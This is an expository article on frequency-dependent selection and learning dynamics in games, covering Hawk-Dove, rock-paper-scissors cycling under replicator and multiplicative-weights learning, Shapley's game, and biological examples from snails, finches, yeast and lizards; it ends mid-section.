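# What learners acquire when a trait is rewarded and then penalised as the population changes

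## How can the same trait be rewarded and then penalised under fixed rules?

Under frequency dependence, a trait's payoff depends on how common that trait and its rivals are in a population. The grove snail, *Cepaea nemoralis*, is a classic example. Its shells come in several colours, and song thrushes form a search image of the most common one, so they take far more snails of that colour than of the rarer ones, as Brisson describes in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* (2018). A rare colour then spreads until it is the common one, and the thrushes turn to it. The colour that once protected a snail now exposes it, although only the make-up of the snail population has changed.

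In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory, which gave such cases a common mathematical framework. The players need not reason. Each inherits, copies or learns a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes a feedback loop in which payoffs depend on the frequencies of the strategies, which in turn change according to the payoffs. The loop can run among animals, people, or computer programs that train against one another. In each case, one can ask what a learner keeps after the reward for a trait has changed sign, perhaps many times. Here, "learner" means anything that reward or selection shapes, including a lineage of bacteria.

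### Hawks and doves

In the Hawk-Dove game two animals want the same resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. Let the resource be worth V = 2 and let an injury cost C = 4. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of the prize and of the injury, so each earns (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. A payoff matrix sets out what each strategy earns against each other strategy:

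| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| a dove earns | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are the fixed rules. What varies is the population state, the list of shares held by each strategy at a given moment. With two strategies a single number is enough, the share of hawks, p. If the animals meet at random, then on average:

hawk's payoff = −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

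dove's payoff = 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

hawk's advantage over the dove = 1 − 2p

When hawks make up 20% of the population, a hawk earns 1.4 and a dove 0.8, so hawks have an advantage of 0.6. When hawks make up 80%, a hawk earns −0.4 and a dove 0.2, so hawks have a disadvantage of 0.6. Fighting is the same act in both populations, and the payoff matrix is unchanged.

For a game with n strategies, write A for the payoff matrix, with entry aᵢⱼ for what strategy i earns against strategy j, and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the population state. Strategy i earns (Ax)ᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ on average, and the population as a whole earns x·Ax, the mean of those payoffs weighted by the shares. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, turns payoffs into change:

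dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]

A strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average. The equation assumes a very large population that mixes at random. For the Hawk-Dove game, it reduces to dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). When only 1% of animals are hawks, a hawk has an advantage of 0.98, but there are so few hawks that their share grows at a rate of only about 0.01. At 20%, the advantage is smaller, but the share grows roughly ten times as fast. Growth stops at 50%, and the population returns to that point from either side. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) gives the general result that if the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize and both actions are present at the start, the share of hawk play settles at V/C.

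An individual can also randomise by playing a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. A mixed strategy has the same mathematical form as a population state, a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Where all players have the same options and payoffs, this means a strategy x that is a best reply to itself, so that z·Ax ≤ x·Ax for every alternative z. Here x plays hawk with probability 1/2. Against it, a hawk, a dove and any mixture of the two all earn 0.5. This equality makes it hard to predict what a learner will acquire. At the equilibrium, an animal that always fights does as well as one that mixes evenly, so the payoffs alone give no reason to expect each individual to mix.

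### Rock, paper, scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a non-transitive game because paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but rock beats scissors. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the population shares of rock, paper and scissors are r, q and s, the average score is s − q for rock, r − s for paper and q − r for scissors.

| population state | rock earns | paper earns | scissors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
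| 60% rock, 20% paper, 20% scissors | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 20% rock, 60% paper, 20% scissors | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

Scissors make up 20% of the population in both rows, so their payoff changes from positive to negative only because the shares of the other two strategies change. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, which gives every action an average payoff of zero.

### When rarity pays and when commonness does

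Hawk-Dove shows negative frequency dependence, in which a trait's advantage falls as the trait becomes more common. Under positive frequency dependence, the advantage rises. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they follow the same convention and nothing if they differ. A convention with share p then has an advantage of 2p − 1 over its one rival, which is −0.6 at 20% and +0.6 at 80%, the Hawk-Dove figures with their signs reversed. Warning colours are another example, because predators learn to avoid a pattern they have met often, and an animal with an unfamiliar pattern gains nothing from their experience. Cyclic dominance, the ring found in rock-paper-scissors, needs a separate name because a trait's advantage there depends on which rival is common.

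These patterns differ greatly in how much they expose a learner to reversals. Under negative frequency dependence, the population tends to move towards the point where the advantage changes sign. Close to that point the trait makes little difference to payoffs, so a learner has little to learn from. Under positive frequency dependence, the population moves away from that point. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this bistability. Whichever convention starts with a large enough share takes over, and a learner meets a reversal only if something else pushes the population across the threshold. In a cyclic game, each strategy's success raises the payoff of the strategy that beats it, so reversals can continue.

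It is also not always obvious what a trait's frequency should be measured against. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026) discuss damselflies in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*. Some female damselflies look like males, which may help them escape harmful mating attempts. If males mistake these females for other males, the benefit of the disguise depends on the number of disguised females relative to real males. If males instead learn to look for whichever kind of female they meet most, the benefit depends only on the ratio among the female forms. Both mechanisms are negative frequency dependence, but they predict different turning points.

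An advantage can also shrink as a trait spreads without ever becoming a disadvantage. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, measured how often advantages shrink and how often they reverse in a very simple setting, *E. coli* bacteria in flasks of glucose solution. They took five mutations from the early generations of a long-running evolution experiment, which biologists had regarded as unconditionally beneficial, and built strains carrying one or two of them. Pairs of strains then competed from starting shares of about 1%, 20%, 80% and 99%. In roughly 80% of pairs, the size of the advantage depended on the starting share. The advantage clearly declined as the strain became more common in about three quarters of competitions, and rose in two.

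In at least two pairs, the advantage became a disadvantage as the strain became more common. Much of the ordinary decline in advantage occurs because the glucose runs out sooner when the faster-growing strain is in the majority, which leaves that strain less time to pull ahead. This can shrink a lead but cannot reverse it, so the reversals must come from some other interaction, which the experiment did not identify. On this evidence, frequency dependence is close to universal, at least among these strains, and reversals are much rarer.

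Ascensao and colleagues also report violations of transitivity, meaning that the gap between two strains differed from what their separate gaps against a third strain would predict. This is a weaker finding than a ring, in which each strain beats the next and the last beats the first. Rings occur in nature, for example among the three mating types of male side-blotched lizards.

### Change from outside

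A trait can gain and lose value for reasons unrelated to its frequency. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, a drought in 1976–77 favoured plants with large, tough seeds. Only finches with unusually powerful beaks could eat them, and beak depth increased. Heavy rain in 1983 brought back smaller, softer seeds and favoured smaller beaks, as Bell describes in *Fluctuating selection* (2010). On this account, a large beak helped in the drought regardless of how many other finches had one. Grant and Grant (2002), in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin’s Finches*, found that selection on size in the medium ground finch ran in both directions equally often over the three decades, mainly because the food supply changed. A reversal of selection did not necessarily return the birds to their earlier form.

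Chevin, Gompert and Nosil (2021), in *Frequency dependence and the predictability of evolution in a changing environment*, distinguish forcing by the environment from feedback from the population's own state, and say that many real populations probably experience both. In one species they cite, negative frequency dependence maintains several female forms, while temperature acts on those same forms earlier in life, regardless of how common each is.

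Observation alone often cannot show whether a trait's success depends on how common it is or on something else. Brisson's main example is an argument by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed that an animal with a rare defence resists disease because the defence is rare. Brisson replies that if many migrants with the same new defence arrived at once, the defence would be common but would still work, because the pathogen would not have adapted to it, so the benefit comes from novelty. Crowding can cause similar confusion, because growth slows in a crowded population even if it contains only one type, whose share is always 100%. Differences in niche size can too. If 10 specialists live in a niche with room for 10, and 90 of another type live in a niche with room for 100,000, the common type multiplies quickly and the rare type cannot grow because its niche is full. To show that rarity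 itself is beneficial, an experimenter has to change the types' shares and keep everything else constant.

The difference affects what would be worth learning. A finch population that adapts to drought does not change the rainfall. In Hawk-Dove, it is worth tracking how the other players behave, and that behaviour changes when many players respond to it.

### Why nothing need be improving

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disc Game Dynamics* that selection and learning cannot, in general, be pictured as a climb in fitness once payoffs depend on frequencies, because the objective "changes in tandem with the population". In the Hawk-Dove game, the average payoff is p(2 − 3p) + (1 − p)(1 − p) = 1 − 2p², where p is the share of hawks. With 20% hawks, it is 0.92. Hawks earn more than doves, so they spread until they reach 50%, where the average is 0.5. Selection favoured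 the better-paid strategy throughout, yet a hawk's payoff fell from 1.4 to 0.5 and a dove's from 0.8 to 0.5.

In this game, the product p(1 − p) rises and is largest at an even split. It measures how mixed the population is and has no particular connection with how well anyone does. In rock-paper-scissors, with the payoffs above, the average payoff is zero in every population state, since one player's win is another's loss. The shares can also travel round a loop and return to where they began, so no measure of the population's state can rise all the way round. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that only narrow classes of game can be read exactly as optimisation. A learner can therefore improve against its current opponents at every step and still end up no better than its earlier self.

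### From populations to a single learner

The replicator equation describes shares in a population, so applying its results to a single learner requires further argument. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, contrast two ways in which strategies change. In imitation, individuals copy neighbours who earn more, and genetic inheritance has much the same effect. In reinforcement learning, an individual scores each of its own actions by trial and error and tends to choose the one with the highest score. They cite behavioural experiments in which about 62% of people's strategic choices were attributed to imitation, leaving a substantial share for other processes. According to *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), however, many interacting reinforcement learners together approximate a replicator equation, with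 expected reward rate in place of fitness.

That result justifies using the equation for large groups of learners, but it doesn't show what any individual learner has acquired. Nunn and colleagues stress that the classical equation cannot distinguish a population in which every animal plays hawk half the time from one in which half the animals always fight and half never do, because p = 0.5 in both. If an animal from the first population were moved into a population of doves, it would still fight in half its contests, whereas one of the constant fighters from the second would fight in all of them.

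Negative frequency dependence can maintain both forms that genes fix at birth and forms that circumstances trigger. Genes and circumstances can also act together. In many turtles, nest temperature determines an embryo's sex, but the threshold temperature differs between families, so part of what turtles inherit is a rule for responding to temperature. Falk and colleagues therefore distinguish how an individual comes to have a particular form from why selection maintains several forms.

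A learner acquires a disposition, which is what it would do across a range of situations if it stopped learning now. Seven candidate dispositions are worth testing, and the Hawk-Dove game is enough to illustrate them.

| candidate | behaviour once learning has stopped |
|---|---|
| fixed tendency | always fights, or always gives way, whatever the others do |
| mixture | draws afresh in each contest with fixed probabilities, such as hawk half the time |
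| random switching | keeps to one action for a while, then changes over without any cue |
| conditional rule | acts on what it observes, for instance "if most rivals fight, give way" |
| general skill | has an ability that helps in every population state, such as judging a rival's strength |
| persistent aim | pursues one end, such as getting the resource, by whatever means a new situation offers |
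| nothing stable | repeats whatever the latest stretch of learning happened to reward |

The candidates can overlap. For example, a good judge of rivals may also follow a conditional rule. Some learners cannot acquire every candidate. Zheng and colleagues note that many simulated learners perceive only their own previous action. Such learners cannot acquire a rule about the current mix of opponents. Behaviour in one population reveals little, because at 50% hawks a mixer, a random switcher and a crowd of fixed types can all produce the same average. Telling them apart requires halting the learning and testing the individual in several population states. Checking whether anything is stable also requires halting the learning at several different times, because whatever a learner does at one moment can look like a settled habit.

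## Does learning settle, circle or spiral outward?

In rock-paper-scissors all three can happen, depending on how much a win is worth compared with a loss. Let a win earn w, let a loss cost l, and let a draw earn nothing. If r, q and s are again the shares of rock, paper and scissors, then on average:

rock's payoff = ws − lq

paper's payoff = wr − ls

scissors' payoff = wq − lr

population average = (w − l)(rq + qs + sr)

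Equal shares are the only Nash equilibrium for any positive w and l. The product of the shares, P = rqs, measures how close the population is to that point. It reaches its maximum of 1/27 when the shares are equal and falls to zero when any strategy dies out. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the rates of its factors, so the replicator equation gives:

(1/P) dP/dt = (w − l) − 3(w − l)(rq + qs + sr)

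= ½(w − l)[(r − q)² + (q − s)² + (s − r)²]

The second line follows because the shares add up to one. The square bracket is positive unless all three shares are equal, so the sign of w − l determines whether learning settles, circles or spirals outward.

If w exceeds l, P rises towards 1/27 and the population spirals in to equal shares. If w equals l, P never changes. For example, a population that starts with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors has P = 0.024, and it cycles forever through the states with that product. Each share swings between about 13% and 60%, and each strategy's payoff changes sign twice per cycle.

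If l exceeds w, P falls and play spirals out towards the edge, where nearly everyone plays rock, then paper, then scissors. While rock dominates, paper grows at rate w and scissors shrink at rate l. If rock's spell lasts for a time T, the share playing scissors is multiplied by e^(−lT). Once paper has taken over, scissors grow back at rate w, so recovering their earlier share takes a time lT/w. Each spell is therefore about l/w times as long as the one before. To an observer who arrived during a late spell, play would look like a fixed habit.

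Endless circling requires wins and losses to balance exactly, and other effects easily disrupt the circling. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (Kuperman, 2026) adds a birth rate to each strategy's payoff, given by u(1 − u)/(u + a), where u is the strategy's own share. The factor 1 − u represents crowding within the type, and a larger a makes mates harder to find. When w = l = 1 and a is below about 0.13, crowding helps rare types enough to bring every mixed population to equal shares. When a is above 1/3, equal shares become unstable. Some combinations of payoffs and a produce an isolated cycle, a loop that play approaches from nearby starting points. The plain replicator equation cannot produce such a cycle in this game.

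### Two learners in place of a population

Multiplicative weights, a common learning rule, makes a single learner's mixed strategy obey the replicator equation. The learner scores each action by the total that action would have earned so far and plays it with probability proportional to e^score, so the learner must find out what its unplayed actions would have earned. The match is exact when the learner updates its scores continuously, and the learner's own average payoff then replaces the population's in the equation.

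In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a wider family of rules called Follow the Regularized Leader. A learner in this family picks the mixed strategy that maximises its accumulated payoff minus a penalty, which usually discourages it from relying on a few actions. Multiplicative weights uses a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a strategy spreads probability across actions. They proved that when two such learners play a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, their play is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Play that starts away from equilibrium therefore never settles at one.

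The proof combines two facts. The first is that a cloud of starting points, plotted by the players' scores, keeps its volume as play goes on, though it can stretch and bend. This is because a player's scores grow at rates that depend on the opponent's strategy, which depends only on the opponent's scores, so no score affects its own growth. The cloud therefore cannot shrink to a point, as it would if all those starts led to the same equilibrium.

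Play also stays within bounds. Suppose two players use multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1, and the first player's current payoff is u, so the second's is −u. The product of the first player's three probabilities changes at the proportional rate −3u, and the product of the second player's changes at +3u. Whoever is winning moves away from an even mixture while the loser moves towards one, and the product of all six probabilities stays constant. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) treats the general form of this quantity as an energy equal to the players' total distance from equilibrium.

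Recurrence follows from an argument that Henri Poincaré published in 1890. Images of the cloud taken at regular intervals all have the same volume. A bounded region cannot hold infinitely many separate images of equal volume, so two must overlap. Running time backwards until the earlier of the two becomes the original cloud shows that a later image overlaps the original, so some of the starting points return to the region where the cloud began. If the learners have more than two actions each, these points need not retrace the same path.

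These learners do acquire something lasting if some actions are not part of any equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the probability of playing those actions falls to zero, after which play circles among the rest. Learning stops only when the sole equilibrium has each player using a single action.

### Why step-by-step learning drifts outward

Real learners and computer programs update in discrete steps. At each step, multiplicative weights multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ε × payoff), where ε is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* proves that this discrete version moves towards the boundary, where some probability is close to zero, from every starting point that uses all actions and is not already an equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras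 (2018) independently proved a more general result that also allows the step size to shrink slowly.

Learning spirals outward because of the rescaling at each step. The logarithm of the rescaling factor is approximately ε times the learner's average payoff plus ½ε² times the variance of the payoffs across its actions. The first term reproduces the continuous equation, which keeps the product of the probabilities constant. The variance term is never negative, so whenever play is not at equilibrium, each step lowers the product slightly, and these reductions accumulate. A smaller step size slows the drift but does not stop it.

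Hofbauer's *Game Dynamics* explains this geometrically. Close to equilibrium, the continuous path is roughly a circle, and a discrete update is a short straight step along the tangent, so it ends just outside the circle. If each step is a tenth of the radius, the distance from the centre grows by only 0.5% per step, but by 37% over a lap of about 63 steps. With steps one tenth as long, the distance still grows by about 3% per lap.

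Discrete generations can turn an inward spiral into an outward one. Suppose an animal leaves 2 offspring after a draw, 3.5 after a win and 1 after a loss. Compared with a draw, a win adds 1.5 offspring and a loss removes 1, so the continuous equation predicts an inward spiral. Hofbauer shows that with separate generations, play spirals outward whenever the square of the draw payoff exceeds the product of the win and loss payoffs. Here the square is 4 and the product is 3.5, so play spirals outward. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows that random fluctuations also push the closed loops of the zero-sum game outward in a finite population. A strategy that becomes rare enough can then disappear, because a finite population consists of whole individuals.

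A learner's probability of choosing an action can repeatedly become tiny and recover. Cheung proved that in two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium that uses every action, and with small enough steps, at least two probabilities fall below any given level infinitely often and climb back above a fixed level infinitely often. For rock-paper-scissors, that fixed level works out to 1/21, or about 5%. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of equilibrium.

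### What the average reaches

Even when play keeps circling, its average over time can settle. Game theorists usually prove this using regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per round by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, in continuous time, the regret of any learner in the family they study is at most a constant divided by the time played, whatever the opponent does.

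In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' time-averaged strategies approach the set of equilibria as both players' regret goes to zero. Let x̄ and ȳ be the first and second players' average strategies, and let ū be the first player's average payoff. If the first player's regret is at most ε₁, none of its actions earns more than ū + ε₁ against ȳ. If the second player's regret is at most ε₂, none of its actions holds the first player's payoff from x̄ below ū − ε₂. So if the players adopted x̄ and ȳ, neither could gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ by changing strategy alone.

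With discrete steps, the step size also matters here. Cheung quotes the standard bound on regret after T rounds, 2ε + C/(εT), where ε is the step size and C depends on the starting point. A step size proportional to 1/√T makes the whole bound shrink like 1/√T. With a fixed step size, the 2ε term remains however long play continues, so the bound shows that the averages get close to equilibrium, but not that they reach it.

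A learner may never hold the averaged strategy at any one moment. On the loop where rock's share swings between 13% and 60%, each action's share averages one third over time. But if learning stopped when the mixture was 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, an opponent who always played paper would win an average of 0.4 a round. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that someone running a simulation can store past strategies and average them afterwards, whereas a real population at a given time has only its current mixture. Averaging across many separate populations would also work if they were spread suitably around the cycle, but that spread would need its own explanation.

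Low regret guarantees much less outside zero-sum games. The record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of such a pattern in which every action played is strictly dominated, meaning that some alternative always earns more.

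The average can also fail to settle in rock-paper-scissors. Under the replicator equation, the time average of a strategy's payoff advantage equals the change in the logarithm of its share divided by the time elapsed. If every share stays above some positive level, each strategy's average advantage goes to zero, so all strategies do equally well against the average population, and that population is an equilibrium. When the payoff lost in a defeat is larger than the payoff gained in a win, the shares have no such lower limit. With w = 1 and l = 2, each spell of dominance lasts about twice as long as the last. At the end of a paper spell, the average so far is about 4/7 paper, 2/7 rock and 1/7 scissors, and at the end of the next spell scissors make up about 4/7. The average keeps moving round a triangle for ever. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this the Shapley triangle, after Lloyd Shapley, who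 discovered the effect in a different game.

### Shapley's game

Shapley's 1964 result concerns fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's past choices. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, the result overturned a common belief that learning was the natural justification for Nash equilibrium. Shapley described a class of games with two players and three actions each. One version keeps the rules of rock-paper-scissors but pays 2 for a win, 1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so both players want to avoid making the same choice. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each action with equal probability.

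Suppose one player plays rock and the other plays paper. The first player eventually switches to scissors, which beat paper. The second then switches to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors and the first to rock. When the second player returns to paper, the same six outcomes start to repeat, and none of them is a draw.

The average does not converge because an action must make up the whole deficit in its score from earlier runs before it can replace the current one. In this version of the game, the length of each run eventually equals twice that of the previous run plus the combined length of the two runs before that. Each run is then about 2.5 times as long as the previous one. The latest run makes up roughly 60% of the history, so the average keeps moving towards the player's most recent action. The learner also takes longer to switch actions with each cycle, even though no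 single action is worth repeating for so long.

These payoffs have a different effect within one population, where a learner faces itself rather than someone else. A single population with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 spirals in to equal shares under the replicator equation. When two learners with the same payoffs each follow that equation near equal shares, the average of their mixtures behaves like the single population and settles. The gap between their mixtures obeys the same equation with its sign reversed, so learners who start with even slightly different mixtures move apart. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the gap shrinks and the average spirals out instead. The zero-sum case is the only one in which neither grows.

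### Which cycles are stable

Biggar and Papadimitriou ask which repeating sequences of play can attract learners in games with any number of players. They call a sequence stable if learners who start anywhere in some region follow it for ever and all approach the same limiting pattern. The second requirement excludes the zero-sum loops, because each starting point there has its own loop.

Best-response dynamics is a continuous relative of fictitious play in which a small fraction of the population is always switching to the current best reply. A sequence is stable under these dynamics if and only if it is stable under the replicator equation. Replicator learners play each action with a probability proportional to e^score, so when one score is far ahead, they play the best action almost every time. On a stable cycle the scores grow with every lap, so the two kinds of learner become harder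 to tell apart.

Between switches, best-responding players repeat their actions and every score grows at a constant rate. A matrix can therefore convert the scores at the start of each such run into the scores at the end. Multiplying the matrices for all the runs in a lap gives a single matrix M for the whole lap. If the cycle is stable, repeated laps bring the scores into fixed proportions, after which each lap multiplies them by λ, the largest eigenvalue of M. The stability test checks that λ is a real number greater than 1, that it is larger in size than every other eigenvalue, and that scores in those proportions produce the intended sequence, with every run lasting a positive time. In the 2, 1, 0 version of Shapley's game, λ is about 273, the sixth power of the roughly 2.5-fold growth per run.

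The test checks a proposed sequence in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game and the length of the sequence. It remains an open question whether anyone can efficiently find a stable cycle, or even determine whether a game has one.

Some cycles can be recognised without a matrix, from a graph of the game's outcomes. An arrow runs from one outcome to another when a single player can make that change without lowering their own payoff. A cycle with no arrows leading out of it is a sink, and Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that every sink cycle attracts replicator learners. The six outcomes of Shapley's game form a sink cycle, since the loser's only profitable change is to the winning reply and the winner cannot change without doing worse. The condition depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so small changes in the payoffs don't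 affect it.

Cycles of four outcomes are a special case involving two players with two actions each, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each lap returns the scores exactly to their starting values, so λ is 1, neighbouring loops all persist and the time average reaches equilibrium. In two-player games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the time average of a longer cycle never converges under fictitious play. This difference helps explain why learning looks well behaved in the smallest games.

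### Zero-sum games as coupled oscillators

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe the circling in symmetric zero-sum games in physical terms. Their building block is the disc game, in which each competitor is a point in a plane. The size of the payoff between two competitors is the area of the parallelogram formed by the arrows from the centre to each of them, and its sign depends on which competitor lies clockwise of the other. Rock, paper and scissors can be placed at three evenly spaced points on a circle around the centre.

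In a disc game, a player gains most by moving at right angles to the line from the centre to its opponent. A population playing against itself therefore responds to its own average position by moving sideways, so it circles the centre without approaching it. A weight on a spring behaves similarly, because its position changes its speed, which in turn changes its position.

Essentially any symmetric zero-sum game can be written as a sum of disc games, exactly or to any desired accuracy. Rock-paper-scissors needs one disc, and larger games may need several. Since the same population moves in all the discs at once, motion in one affects motion in the others, and the replicator equation becomes a system of coupled oscillators. Oscillators with different periods rarely return to their starting state together, but the system is recurrent, so it comes arbitrarily close. This decomposition also covers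 games in which some competitors are simply better than others and play converges. It does not cover Shapley's game, which is not zero-sum.

### Is the cycle the solution?

There are limits to what a better learning rule can achieve. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe families of games in which every rule that always moves towards a better reply, and varies continuously with the payoffs, misses the equilibrium in some of the games. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues cite a related result that no uncoupled rule, meaning one in which players do not use one another's payoffs, reaches equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

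*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) goes further. It proves that for some games, no continuous rule that maps the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones reaches equilibrium from every starting point. This holds even for rules designed with full knowledge of the game. The proof uses degenerate games, whose character would change if the payoffs changed slightly. A companion result for approximate equilibria covers a large enough set of games that a game drawn at random has a nonzero chance of being in it.

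Papadimitriou and Piliouras concluded that the meaning of a game lies in the stable outcomes of its dynamics, whether or not these are equilibria. Shapley's game is the best case for this view. Learners leave its equilibrium, and two quite different learning rules lead them to the cycle. The two players also do better on the cycle, where their payoffs total 3 in every round, compared with an average of 2 at equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou report that in a three-player game with a similar cycle, the advantage over equilibrium can be much larger.

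The case is weaker in zero-sum games, where the plain replicator equation does not draw play towards any particular loop. The size of the swings depends on where play started, and with discrete steps the loops do not last. Equilibrium also has a practical advantage, because a player who plays its equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game against any opponent. A learner near the edge of the rock-paper-scissors cycle could lose almost every round to an opponent who knew its current mixture.

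Learners can also be designed to reach equilibrium in zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, analysed an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which uses the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. They proved that the players' current strategies converge, whereas ordinary multiplicative weights guarantees this only for their average over time. The optimistic version's small correction counteracts the outward drift. Some forms of regularised training also stop the circling.

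The two views therefore conflict less than they appear to. Equilibrium is a good standard for a player in a zero-sum game who wants to avoid being exploited, and a suitable algorithm can meet it. But it fails as a prediction of what ordinary learners will be doing at a given moment in zero-sum games that require mixed strategies, and it fails more badly in Shapley's game, where even their average play keeps moving. A stable cycle is the better prediction where one exists. Many games may have neither a stable equilibrium nor a stable cycle, because learning can also be chaotic, and there is still no general method for working out where it leads.

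## Is the mixture held by the population or by each individual?

At the Hawk-Dove equilibrium, a population of half constant hawks and half constant doves has the same average play and payoffs as one whose members each fight half the time. The first population has a polymorphism, the lasting coexistence of distinct inherited types, while each member of the second carries the whole mixture. A population that combines hawks, doves and individuals who play both ways does equally well as long as hawk makes up half of all play. Selection then favours no combination over another, so chance can shift the proportions.

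### What can break the tie

The tie holds only at the equilibrium. If p is again the share of hawk play, an even mixer earns the average of the hawk's and the dove's payoffs, (3 − 4p)/2, while the population as a whole earns 1 − 2p². The difference is:

mixer's advantage over the population average = ½(1 − 2p)²

The mixer's advantage over the average is zero at an even split and positive everywhere else. The advantage is only 0.02 when hawks make up 60% of play, but 0.18 when they make up 80%. The rarer fixed type does even better than the mixer while the imbalance lasts, but does worse than average when the imbalance reverses, whereas the mixer beats the average in both cases. Mixers should therefore tend to accumulate in populations that often undergo large disturbances, while in a calm population their advantage may be too small to matter.

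A bottleneck, in which very few individuals found the next population, has a stronger effect. Suppose a single animal starts a colony. A hawk's descendants all fight and average −1 per contest, a dove's all share and average 1, and a mixer's average 0.5. The dove's colony does best at first, but a single hawk that arrives there earns 2 per contest, and its descendants spread. Doves can spread in the hawk's colony in the same way. Only the mixer's colony starts at equilibrium, because a single founder can pass on the whole mixture.

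If opponents can recognise individuals, unpredictability can help or hurt, depending on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a known rock player loses every round to anyone who remembers it, so each individual does better by mixing. In Hawk-Dove, sensible rivals give way to a known hawk, which then gets 2 each time. Predictability helps that hawk, so recognition can help to keep fixed types in place.

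Inheritance also matters, because selection can only act on the variants that mutation and mating supply. The clearest evidence comes from yeast.

### Yeast that evolved both kinds of mixture

Yeast cells prefer the sugar glucose. To live on another sugar, galactose, they must switch on a set of genes called the GAL network, which takes considerable resources to run. When both sugars are present, some cells in a genetically identical population switch the network on and others leave it off. Healey, Axelrod and Gore (2016), in *Negative frequency-dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population*, asked whether these cells were playing a mixed strategy.

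They engineered one strain that kept the network on and another that kept it off, then grew the two together from 60 different starting shares until the sugars ran out. Each strain increased its share when it was rare, and the two did equally well when about 40% of cells were "on". While glucose lasted, the "on" cells grew more slowly because they were expressing extra genes. Once glucose ran low, they could live on the galactose, but the more of them there were, the less each one got. As in Hawk-Dove, the balance point was not the best outcome for the group, since populations with a much larger share of "on" cells reached full density sooner.

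Ordinary yeast, which mixes the "on" and "off" states, could spread through a population of either engineered strain. As the theory predicts, its advantage over the "off" strain shrank towards zero as it took over. Its advantage over the "on" strain stayed much the same whatever its share of the population, perhaps because the engineering made the "on" cells activate the GAL network more strongly than normal cells do.

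Healey and colleagues then let eight populations of each engineered strain evolve for about 250 generations in the two sugars. All sixteen populations ended up with both "on" and "off" cells. To find out what each individual had inherited, the researchers isolated single cells, grew a colony from each and tested the colonies separately.

In all eight populations descended from the "off" strain, some colonies were the original type and others were mutants that were always on. In all eight descended from the "on" strain, most cells were mixers, each able to give rise to both forms.

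Both sets of populations grew on the same sugars, so the payoffs alone cannot explain why one set evolved fixed types and the other evolved mixers. The difference came from the starting genotype, and all eight populations in each set evolved the same way. Healey and colleagues leave open why the genotype had this effect. The evolved mixers also differed from wild yeast, because their "off" cells stayed off after the glucose was gone, whereas those of wild yeast quickly switch on.

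### Lizards with three throat colours

Male side-blotched lizards, *Uta stansburiana*, have orange, blue or yellow throats in the breeding season. Orange males fight for large territories with several females and take females from blue males. Blue males guard one or two females closely, which keeps yellow males away. Yellow males hold no territory and mate in secret. They succeed most on the large territories that orange males struggle to patrol. The New York Times (2026) recounts how the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively recognised the pattern as rock-paper-scissors. Their 1996 model assumed that colour was inherited, but other researchers argued that males took on different colours in response to their surroundings.

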